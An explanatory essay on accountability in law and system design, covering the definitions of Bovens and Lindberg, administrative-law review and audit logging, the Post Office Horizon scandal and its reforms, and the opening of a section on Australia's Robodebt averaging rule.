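# Accountability as a Design Requirement for Algorithmic and Autonomous Systems, and Its Legal Origins

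## What accountability means in law and public administration

Accountability is a relation in which one party, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and bring about consequences. Ministers are accountable to parliament in this sense, and company directors to their shareholders. The idea is several centuries older than computers, and many of the procedures used to enforce it, such as audits, written reasons and judicial review, developed in government. Since the 1990s, lawyers, regulators and computer scientists have tried to build software, and machines such as automated cars, that support this relation by leaving enough evidence for a court or an auditor to find out what happened and who must answer for it.

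In ordinary political use, "accountability" is a vague word. The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, calls it a "hurrah-word", one that nobody can be against. He cites his American colleague Melvin Dubnick, who found that between fifty and seventy bills proposed in each two-year term of the US Congress had the word in their titles. Most hardly used it again, let alone defined it.

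### Two origin stories

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, follows Dubnick in tracing accountability to Norman England. In 1085 William I required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Royal agents assessed the holdings and listed them in the Domesday Books, and the landowners had to swear oaths of fealty. By the early twelfth century the crown ruled through central audits and took accounts twice a year. Jones (2018) also treats Domesday as essentially an accounting document, from which the English Exchequer and its "charge and discharge" method eventually grew. An official was charged with the sums he owed and discharged them by showing what he had paid in or properly spent.

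Historians still argue over what William wanted the survey for, and *The Acta of William the Conqueror, Domesday Book, the Oath of Salisbury* (2021) describes the debate as vigorous and long-standing. Even so, the Norman story explains well why accountability involves lists, auditors and fixed dates. It explains less well who answers to whom today. William held his subjects to account, whereas citizens now hold the authorities to account, as Bovens points out, which is an almost complete reversal.

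*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) begins with the reversal. The paper, by two software engineers from the Technical University of Munich, roots the concept of accountability in liberalism and names John Locke and Adam Smith as the first to use it, to mean that official representatives have to justify their actions to someone, ultimately their sovereign. In *Mapping accountability*, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg (2013) explains Locke's argument that accountability is possible only when the governed and the governors are separate. Once citizens hand decisions to a government, they need some way to make it answer for those decisions.

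The liberal story explains who has a right to the account and why, and the Norman one explains what an account looks like. Licht (2017), a legal history of accountability and fiduciary loyalty, treats both kinds of accountability as responses to the same problem, which is that an agent knows things his principal does not. For example, a medieval lord could not follow his steward around the manor all year, and a voter cannot sit in on cabinet meetings.

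The word "accountability" became popular much later, with the public-sector reforms of the Thatcher government in Britain and the Clinton administration in the United States. According to Bovens, French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent and do not distinguish it from "responsibility".

### The definitions of Bovens and Lindberg

Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to check whether a given official was accountable. His definition has seven elements, all of which must be present. For example, a café owner asks the town council for a permit to put tables on the pavement, the council refuses, and local law lets her appeal to a tribunal.

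| Bovens's element | The refused permit |
|---|---|
| 1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum | The council is the actor and the tribunal is the forum |
| 2. The actor has an obligation | The council must respond to the appeal whether it wants to or not |
| 3. The obligation is to explain and justify | The council states that the tables would leave less than the 1.5 metres its rules reserve for wheelchairs |
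| 4. The account concerns the actor's conduct | The council accounts for this refusal: who measured, and which rule they applied |
| 5. The forum can pose questions | The tribunal asks where the officer measured, and why the bar next door has a permit |
| 6. The forum can pass judgement | The tribunal finds that the officer measured beside a lamp post, at the one narrow point |
| 7. The actor may face consequences | The tribunal cancels the refusal and orders the council to decide again |

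These elements occur in three stages. The actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. Bovens ties "answerability" to the second stage, where the forum can question whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. This stage is easy to leave out. A council that sends an applicant a form letter and takes no questions has completed only the first stage.

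The seventh element, the possibility of consequences, was controversial. Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees, because without possible consequences the actor is merely volunteering information, but he avoids the word "sanction", which sounds formal and punitive. A forum can also approve or reward. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but still secures redress. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself either. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

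Lindberg surveyed the literature and reduced accountability to five conditions. There is an agent who gives the account, a domain where the agent has power, and a principal who receives the account. The principal has the right to require the agent to report, explain and justify decisions in that domain, and the right to sanction the agent for failing to do so.

Lindberg argues that the last condition requires, at its core, only a right to punish a failure to inform or justify. A right to punish the decision itself gives the principal extra leverage, but accountability does not depend on it. Suppose the council explains its refusal fully and honestly, and the explanation shows that it misread its own rule. Under Lindberg's minimum, the council has met its obligation even if nobody can do anything about the refusal. Under Bovens's definition, the forum judges the council's conduct, and the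 council can face consequences for the misreading.

Lindberg, too, uses the ombudsman as an example, since an ombudsman typically cannot punish an agency for what it did but can go to court if the agency withholds information. He accuses Bovens's "Utrecht School" of reinventing the wheel and of misreading "sanction" as punishment only. The dispute over "sanction" is largely about wording, but the two also disagree in substance about what should trigger consequences, and this affects design. If the offence is failing to account, a missing record may itself be the breach. If the forum is to judge conduct, the record must also be detailed enough to compare what happened with what should have happened.

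Kacianka and Pretschner think computer scientists should state which definition of accountability a system is meant to satisfy, without declaring one definition the best. They also contrast Bovens, who they say requires regular updates, with Lindberg, whose principal can demand an account at any time. But none of Bovens's seven elements requires regularity; he says only that officials often have a duty to give regular updates.

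Lindberg's version also fits some cases poorly, because it starts with the principal transferring power to the agent. That describes voters and ministers, but not a court and a council. The court never gave the council its powers, and Bovens notes that courts are forums without being principals. Lindberg is more explicit that accountability needs some evidence of the agent's conduct and a standard clear enough to separate acceptable conduct from unacceptable. He is also more explicit that the agent must have discretion, since someone who only carries out another's will is not a proper object of accountability.

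### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Some writers use "accountability" far more broadly. *Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell, 2005) lists transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness as five dimensions of accountability. Bovens objects that nobody can measure these on one scale, so the broad concept cannot be used to determine whether a given official is accountable. The objection is strong for system designers because the five dimensions place different requirements on a system.

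Transparency means that information is open to anyone who looks. If the council publishes every refusal and measurement online, it is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a tribunal, court or ombudsman can question it. Accountability also occurs without transparency, as when a tribunal examines confidential files behind closed doors. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, budgets and laws that steer conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain their conduct.

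People frequently conflate responsibility and liability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) distinguishes them, and separates both from causation, with the example of someone who leaves a cleaning robot in a room with a vase and returns an hour later to find the vase broken. The cause may be the robot, a cat that came in through the window, or a small earthquake. If the robot broke the vase, the owner may be responsible for running it in a room it was not meant for, or the manufacturer for selling it for use in rooms with vases without giving it a way to detect them. If the cat did, the person who left the window open is possibly responsible. Liability is a legal question that people have to judge. If an attacker had hijacked the robot,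 the attacker would be the root cause, but a court might hold the owner liable for never installing the security updates.

A party can also be liable without having to explain what happened. Under strict liability, the law makes a party compensate the victim without proof of fault, so a manufacturer can pay in full and never say what went wrong. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who come forward to answer, from liable parties, who come forward to compensate. The paper favours strict liability for some harms because it works when fault is hard to trace.

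### The tools of administrative law

Bovens regards courts as the least ambiguous of the forums that hold a public body to account, since they test conduct against detailed legal standards. Administrative law, which governs public bodies, has developed several devices for testing conduct this way, and designers of computer systems later borrowed them.

The first is the duty to give reasons. English common law imposes no general duty to do so. The House of Lords acknowledged this in *Doody* (1993), a case about prisoners serving life sentences, but held that fairness can require reasons in a particular setting. It found that the prisoners needed them partly to know whether they had grounds for a challenge. Statutes and regulations often impose the duty where the common law does not. A planning authority that refuses permission, for instance, must state its reasons. These can be short, but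 the Lords said in *South Buckinghamshire v Porter* (2004) that they must be intelligible and adequate, so that the reader can see why the authority decided the main disputed issues as it did.

In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the café should have its tables. In the GCHQ case of 1984, which arose from a ban on trade unions at a British intelligence agency, Lord Diplock grouped the grounds of review into three categories that English lawyers still use. Illegality covers a council that misunderstands its powers or refuses the permit because the owner criticised the mayor. It also covers a council that follows a policy so rigidly that it will not consider an unusual case, which becomes relevant once software applies the policy. Irrationality covers a decision so unreasonable that no sensible authority could have reached it, and claimants seldom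 succeed on that ground alone. Procedural impropriety covers unfair process, such as relying on a damaging report that the applicant never saw. Human rights law has since added proportionality in some cases. If a claim succeeds, the court usually quashes the decision and sends it back to the council, which may lawfully refuse again for better reasons.

American federal law puts more weight on the agency's written record. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency that denies a written application to give, in most cases, a brief statement of the grounds. It also requires courts to set aside action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" after reviewing the record. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) the Supreme Court held that a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency itself gave, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend it in court on new ones. *Citizens to Preserve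 Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) applied similar logic to evidence. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a park in Memphis without formal findings, and the government defended him with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Court rejected these as after-the-fact rationalisations and sent the case back for review on the full record before the Secretary when he decided.

The rule gives officials a reason to write down their reasons while they decide, but it does not guarantee that what they write is true. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. The Court could find this because the lower court had ordered disclosure beyond the record that the department first supplied. An agency that hides its real motive behind an orderly record will often pass judicial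 review.

This body of law is attractive to system designers because it provides for a record that an outsider can test, made at the time of the decision and tied to a rule that already existed. The term "reviewability" also comes from this law. A decision process is reviewable if all its human and technical steps are recorded so that an outsider can test them.

### How the idea reached computing

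In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, that computers were eroding accountability. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, restated the argument in 2022. It starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which requires that a person caused a harm and was at fault in doing so. Nissenbaum then described four barriers that keep anyone from stepping forward:

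- *Many hands.* So many people and firms contribute to a system that no one can easily tell who caused the harm.
- *Bugs.* Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, so an error no longer looks like anyone's fault.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* People blame the machine, which has no moral agency, and stop looking for the person.
- *Ownership without liability.* Firms claim strong property rights in software while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what it does.

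Dennis Thompson had already named the first barrier, the problem of many hands, in 1980, writing about government officials. Bovens describes four ways forums get around it. They can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds individual accountability the most just, but courts often prefer to hold the organisation to account because they then don't have to work out who did what. Better records make it easier to hold individuals to account, which is one argument for keeping them.

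Machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data, raises all four barriers, according to Cooper and colleagues. Different teams frame the problem, pick the data, train the model and monitor it in use. Many start from a general-purpose model that a large company has already trained, itself the work of many hands. Machine learning also changes how developers can account for errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses tumours at the expected rate, the developers can say that it performs to specification; if it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug. Either way, the patient whose tumour was missed gets no answer, although people chose the 94% threshold and decided to deploy the system.

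On ownership, they point to vendors who refuse outside audits, citing trade secrecy, and to manufacturers of automated systems who blame the human user. They also dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it treats the algorithm as the accountable party.

The paper relies on examples and does not measure how often the barriers defeat a real inquiry. It also contains evidence that they can be overcome. When journalists reported racial bias in a risk-assessment tool used on criminal defendants, its maker, Northpointe, blamed a mathematical conflict between definitions of fairness. Many researchers in the field nevertheless treated unfair results as something that model builders have to correct, and the excuse became much less persuasive.

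Computer scientists, meanwhile, had begun to use "accountability" for a technical property. In an influential 2008 paper, Daniel Weitzner and colleagues proposed that engineers should not only try to prevent leaks of personal data but also make them easy to trace, leaving punishment to the existing legal system. European data protection law later made accountability an express principle. Much of the research that followed did not define the term. *How Accountability is Implemented and Understood in Research Tools* (Kacianka, Beckers, Kelbert and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 papers describing practical systems and found no common definition or accepted architecture. Most of the systems dealt with privacy and security, and none seemed to deal with physical safety. Kacianka and Pretschner later summed up the finding by saying that systems often implement something and then just call it accountability.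 The Munich group had its own model to promote, which gave it a motive to find the field in disorder, but its complaint closely matches Dubnick's about Congress.

### Logs, audit trails and machines that move

Most of these systems rely on logs, which are records of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. Programmers have traditionally kept logs for their own purposes, in text files with no common format that may be of little use to a judge. In the example of the broken vase, suppose the robot logs each time its bumper touches something. An expert might know that it hits a wall about every 30 seconds when crossing the room and every 5 seconds when turning, so a bump after 15 seconds suggests an unexpected object. That object could be the vase, or it could be the cat, which then took fright and knocked the vase over.

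Kacianka and colleagues therefore ask that a log be sound (it records only what really happened), complete (it omits nothing it should contain) and tamper-proof, and that logging not slow the system down. Completeness is the hardest to achieve because the designer must guess in advance which events will matter. They propose making logs extendable, so that after the first broken vase the robot can also start recording its position or the force of each bump. These additional records can help explain later breakages, but not the first.

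An audit trail is a broader, ordered set of records, from machines and people, that a reviewer can use to reconstruct how an outcome came about. For the café, it would include the officer's measurements, the entry in the permit software, any emails between departments and the refusal letter. A reviewer with only the software's log might confirm that the software applied the 1.5-metre rule correctly but learn nothing about the lamp post.

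The stakes are higher for cyber-physical systems, such as drones, robots and automated cars, whose software senses and moves things in the physical world. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, observe that nobody can test such systems completely or undo what they do. Unlike a permit, which a council can reissue, a collision cannot be reversed.

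The definitions are also hard to apply to these machines. Kacianka and Pretschner tried to express Lindberg's conditions in formal notation, as a step towards their later causal models. The right to sanction was the hardest condition to express, because a machine feels neither remorse nor pain. They replaced it with a requirement that some person or company either built the component, and so can change its future behaviour, or knows what it is doing and can intervene. Engineers can work with this rule, but in Bovens's terms the power to reprogram a car is a form of control, and it doesn't settle who has to explain to the forum what the car did.

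## The Post Office Horizon scandal: a computer's records as evidence

Horizon is the accounting system that Britain's post offices began to use in 1999. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu supplied it to the Post Office, which the government owns. Sub-postmasters run most of the branches under contract and must account to the Post Office for the cash and stock they hold. For about fifteen years the Post Office used Horizon's figures to demand money from sub-postmasters whose branches seemed to be short, and to prosecute hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Many times, faults in the software created a shortfall in the accounts when no cash was missing.

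Accountability between the Post Office and its sub-postmasters was one-sided. A sub-postmaster had to explain every missing pound to the Post Office, which could question her, judge her and take her to court. If she thought Horizon's figure was wrong, she could not search the data centre that held the evidence.

### How a false shortfall arose

Horizon worked on much the same principle as the medieval Exchequer's "charge and discharge". Each stamp sold, pension paid out or bag of banknotes delivered changed the amount a branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period (a week at first, about a month from 2005), the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the totals. If the count was less than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall.

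Shortfalls can have ordinary causes, such as a mistyped amount or a dishonest assistant. But a software fault could also raise the expected figure while the cash in the safe stayed the same. The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes each of the known faults. One came to light in October 2015, when a user at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, was booking in £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so the user pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery four times. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu searched for similar events and found 112, at 88 branches, over five years.

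An older fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, arose from the way the first version of Horizon stored data. Each terminal in a branch kept a copy of the accounts and exchanged updates with the others. Sometimes a terminal stopped receiving updates, so it did not show cash transfers that staff had already entered, and staff entered them again.

From 2005, a branch could not start a new accounting period in Horizon until the sub-postmaster had either made good any shortfall, even a disputed one, or accepted it as a debt to settle later. The Post Office interpreted the contract as making sub-postmasters liable for these shortfalls. Some who could not pay declared cash they did not have so that the books would balance. The false declaration allowed prosecutors to bring a charge of false accounting, even where they could not show that anyone had taken money.

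Josephine Hamilton, who ran a shop and post office in a Hampshire village, pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,000, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. Its investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft.

### The convictions and the two judgments

Counts of the convictions vary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) refers only to "hundreds" of wrongly convicted sub-postmasters. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 between 2000 and 2015, which is the usual figure for the Post Office's own prosecutions. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) gives a reported total of over 900, which appears to include other prosecutors' cases.

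Courts began to overturn the convictions after a civil case. Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, in the High Court (2019), ruled on technical questions known as the Horizon Issues. He held that bugs could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times, in both the original system and the online version that replaced it in 2010. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. He found that the original system was "not remotely robust", that the first online version was somewhat better but did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it, and that the version in use by 2019 was far more robust.

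The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then referred 42 convictions to the Court of Appeal. They arose from prosecutions between 2003 and 2013, according to the court's judgment in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021). The court quashed 39 of the convictions in April 2021 and upheld the other three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon. A later Court of Appeal judgment, *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited*, explains that a "Horizon case" is one in which the reliability of Horizon data was essential to the prosecution.

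The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed a further group of convictions in July 2021, but hearing every appeal would have taken many years. In 2024 Parliament instead passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own. Letters notifying people were still arriving in February 2026, when a woman in Northumberland learned that her conviction from a 1998 prosecution had been quashed. The Act excluded cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions. According to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, and had still not finished reviewing the cases in July 2026.

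### What the audit store held, and who could see it

Horizon had an audit trail. Fujitsu copied every branch's transactions into a separate audit store, kept them for at least seven years and added digital seals that would reveal any later change to the stored copy. The seals could not show whether a record was correct when it entered the store. At Dalmellington, the store would have held four sealed, unaltered entries for a single bag of cash.

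The sub-postmaster had no access to the store, but she could print reports from her own terminal. In the original version of Horizon, these covered about the last six weeks. The technical experts on both sides of the civil case agreed that some causes of a shortfall were difficult or impossible to identify from those reports. Helpline staff often could not identify the cause either.

Only the Post Office could order an extract from the store, which it did by sending Fujitsu an "audit record query", or ARQ. Its contract included 720 ARQs a year, and it had to pay for any more. In *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal examined each appellant's case and in many found nothing to suggest that the Post Office had obtained ARQ data. Typically, the Post Office had not investigated whether the Horizon figures were right, and it had no proof of an actual loss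 apart from those figures.

When investigators did order an extract, they received a spreadsheet that contained less information than the store. In 2012 a sub-postmaster at Lepton, in Yorkshire, disputed a reversed payment for a customer's telephone bill. Horizon had reversed the payment automatically after a connection failed, but the data that the Post Office consulted suggested that he had reversed it himself. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, explained that the underlying logs could show that the reversal was automatic, but the standard spreadsheet might not. The store had recorded who, or what, made the entry, but the extract omitted that information.

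Defendants also had no list of faults to look for. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and a much larger collection of incident reports, and the Post Office resisted handing over the error log even in the civil case. When the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra in 2010 for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, she blamed Horizon. She had her own expert and received some ARQ data. Three days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a Fujitsu report on a newly discovered bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches, but they did not disclose it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

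The Court of Appeal concluded that such failures of investigation and disclosure had made a fair trial impossible in all 39 cases, which the Post Office conceded. The court also made a graver finding in all 39 cases, that bringing the prosecutions at all was an affront to the conscience of the court. The Post Office had contested this for most of the appellants. In the judges' view, it had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a definite loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise, while withholding the material they would have needed.

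The records people kept about Horizon were also incomplete. In 2013 the Post Office began holding weekly calls to pool what its departments knew about problems with the system. That summer Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, recorded that someone had given an instruction to shred the minutes. He reminded the Post Office that shredding them would breach its duty to record and keep such material.

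### Who could change a branch's accounts

For years the Post Office told sub-postmasters, journalists and members of parliament that nobody could alter a branch's transactions remotely. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support centre in the early 2000s, testified that he and his colleagues had done it. Fujitsu's witnesses at first disputed much of his account and then conceded the main points.

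In the original version of Horizon, support staff could insert a transaction through a branch's terminal, and it could appear under the user name of whoever had logged on. Neither the sub-postmaster nor a court reading the record later could distinguish that transaction from one the sub-postmaster had made. In the online version, staff could use a special tool to insert a "balancing transaction", which left an identifiable mark. Some also had privileged access to the central database and could edit or delete entries. Until July 2015, the log of privileged access recorded when these users logged on and off, but not what they did in between.

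Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. It is much harder to establish how often this caused a shortfall, partly because the relevant logs are so limited. Even Fujitsu's own evidence developed slowly. The *Draft Witness Statement of Torstein Olav Godeseth*, prepared on Fujitsu's behalf, covers balancing transactions and privileged access, but still contains a note asking the company whether other forms of remote access existed.

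In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss the bug that the lawyers kept from Misra, which had hidden discrepancies from branches while leaving them in the central accounts. They considered three ways to correct it, one of which was for Fujitsu to write a new value into each branch's accounts. According to a note of the meeting, this could lead to questions about "tampering" and would mean changing branch data without telling the branch. The people who ran the system therefore understood by then why a record should show who had changed it.

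### Requirements for a usable record

Horizon's failures suggest fairly specific requirements. A record that may serve as evidence has to be complete. For Horizon, that would have meant recording every transaction, automatic reversals, failed connections, the software version in use on the day, and a link to any fault Fujitsu had already found in that version. Extendable logs, which Kacianka and colleagues recommend, would have helped with faults found later, but Fujitsu had already logged elsewhere much of what the defendants needed.

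Every entry also needs to identify who made it. Support staff should have had to use their own names and record the reason for each change and the value it replaced, and the branch should have been notified. These requirements would not stop a dishonest administrator, though technical means of detecting altered records can help there. But most of the known interventions were engineers' attempts to repair something, and a simple rule against acting under another person's name would have made those visible.

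Anyone accused on the basis of a record must also be able to examine it in the same detail as her accuser, without asking her accuser to pay for it. Horizon met this requirement least, and it is harder to satisfy than it sounds. In the civil case, the claimants eventually received thousands of error logs and hundreds of thousands of incident reports, but they could use them only because they had outside funding and an expert with months to read them. A sub-postmaster facing a magistrate could have done little with the same files. She would have needed at least an extract of her own branch's data, a short list of faults that could have produced her shortfall, and an independent person to explain both.

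### The presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, English law required the Post Office, at least formally, to prove that Horizon worked, which could have compensated for these weaknesses. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact stated in it only if the party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy.

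In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacement. It argued that most errors come from people entering wrong data, which the test did little to catch, and that proving a computer had worked properly was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex and connected. It also noted that a party might need to rely on output from someone else's computer. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while Fujitsu was still installing Horizon.

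The courts relied on an old common-law presumption that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers and traffic lights, are working properly unless there is evidence that they are not. According to the Ministry of Justice, if the defence shows that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that it was.

A defendant can meet that seemingly modest demand only if she can find evidence of a fault, and in these cases Fujitsu held the evidence. Judges could also be impatient with defendants who tried. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords about June Tooby, who defended herself in a case over Capture, an accounting program that preceded Horizon. He said that she explained to the judge why she thought the computer was wrong, and that the judge would not listen.

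Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from simple devices such as breath-testing machines. The criticism is strong because a breath-testing machine does one thing, and police can check it against a sample of known strength. Horizon linked thousands of branches, changed constantly, and could work correctly at one counter while duplicating entries at the next.

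Solicitors Journal adds that the Post Office argued for the repeal in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, and then prosecuted sub-postmasters without having to show that Horizon worked. The Post Office plainly benefited from the repeal, but the consultation came before the Law Commission's 1997 report, so the response can hardly have been an attempt to protect Horizon's records in particular.

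Even so, section 69 may not have helped much. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords allowed a store detective with no expertise in computers to satisfy the test by saying that the tills had given no trouble. A Post Office manager could perhaps have said the same about Horizon. The Court of Appeal also quashed the convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose, which the law already required it to do. But in every contested case, the old test would at least have given the defence a witness to question about how anyone knew the system was working.

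### Attempts at reform

The government ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It proposed to change the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting systems and automated fraud detection. The existing rule would still apply to evidence that a device merely captures or records. The Ministry of Justice's examples were text messages, photographs, data extracted from mobile phones and breathalyser readouts.

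The main argument for keeping a presumption is the expense of doing without one. Almost every prosecution now involves some computer evidence, and courts hear many driving cases that depend on routine readings. If the prosecution had to prove in each case that the machine was working, it would need a certificate or a witness for a fact hardly ever in doubt, and defendants with no real complaint could use the requirement to cause delay. EMM Legal's *'Hard Cases Make Bad Laws'* describes the possible reform as one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation.

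Ministers from both main parties have relied on this argument. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron quoted a Conservative and a Labour minister giving almost identical answers in 2024. She replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it is all the more important to be able to test it in law.

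The cost argument is convincing against a rule that covers every machine, but much less so against one that covers only complex systems or disputed evidence. The scope of a narrower rule is difficult to define, however. The ministry distinguishes between generating evidence and recording it, but this does not really explain why breathalysers should be exempt, because they also use software to calculate their readings. A better reason to exempt them is that they are standard devices that the police can test independently.

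Several of the proposed replacements try to match the burden to the risk:

- Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, would create three tiers of scrutiny and move the burden to the prosecution.
- In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall, with Mason and several computer scientists, proposed that the party relying on a system should begin by disclosing its known faults and how its owner manages them. It would have to prove the system reliable only if that disclosure gave cause for doubt.
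- An amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, which the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti moved in February 2026, would simply have restored section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity, supported it.

The two-stage proposal fits the Horizon cases best because it starts with the error log, which defendants could not get, and it keeps routine evidence easy to use. Restoring section 69 would be simpler, but the ministry points out that its wording could now cover every email and social media post.

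Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 11 February after the minister, Baroness Levitt, asked for more time (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By the next debate, on 10 March, the government had decided to work through the rules of criminal procedure instead and leave the presumption in place. Kidron called this a "quick fix" in that debate and asked how a person accused because of a computer glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

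The rules that followed were narrower than the campaigners had wanted. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) warn of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to establish in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The changes would encourage compliance with conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of these requires the prosecution to prove that information supplied by a person was accurate if a machine's output depends on it. This would cover a mistyped figure, but not obviously a bug that turns one correct entry into four.

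The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) placed the proposal in Part 20 of the rules, which covers hearsay. The next set of amendments, the Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect in October and did not change Part 20.

### Who has had to answer

The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It dealt mainly with compensation and the harm to sub-postmasters and their families, who attributed at least 13 suicides to the affair. Williams also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. He left the details of who knew what, and when, to later volumes. The government publishes its progress on his recommendations in a dashboard, last updated in October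 2026 according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026).

Individuals have only recently begun to face proceedings. *Two solicitors linked to Post Office scandal charged with misconduct* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported in June that the two would go before the solicitors' disciplinary tribunal. The Metropolitan Police are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. By 30 November 2026 they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

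## Robodebt and the administrative-law model of a reviewable decision

The software in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended, unlike the faulty Horizon software that produced false shortfalls, but the rule they had given it was unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used tax records to calculate that hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients owed it money. Government lawyers had doubted the method before the scheme began, and a tribunal rejected it hundreds of times, mostly while the scheme was running.

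### The averaging rule

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients with part-time or casual jobs reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The Australian Taxation Office held the total that each employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt spread this total evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

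Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. Her employer's tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which Robodebt divides by 26 to get A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by that amount 13 times and that she owes A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

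The annual total and the division are both correct, but averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people with a steady full-time wage seldom need a benefit.

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data before Robodebt. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that in the older process, a compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies by hand, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped this review. The system gave the recipient an income figure and left her to disprove it. If she didn't reply, or her explanation was unsatisfactory, it raised a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee" on the assumption that she was to blame. The government deducted repayments from later benefits, seized tax refunds and used debt collectors. The woman in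 the example would have had to find payslips or bank statements, perhaps several years old, to show that she had been out of work.

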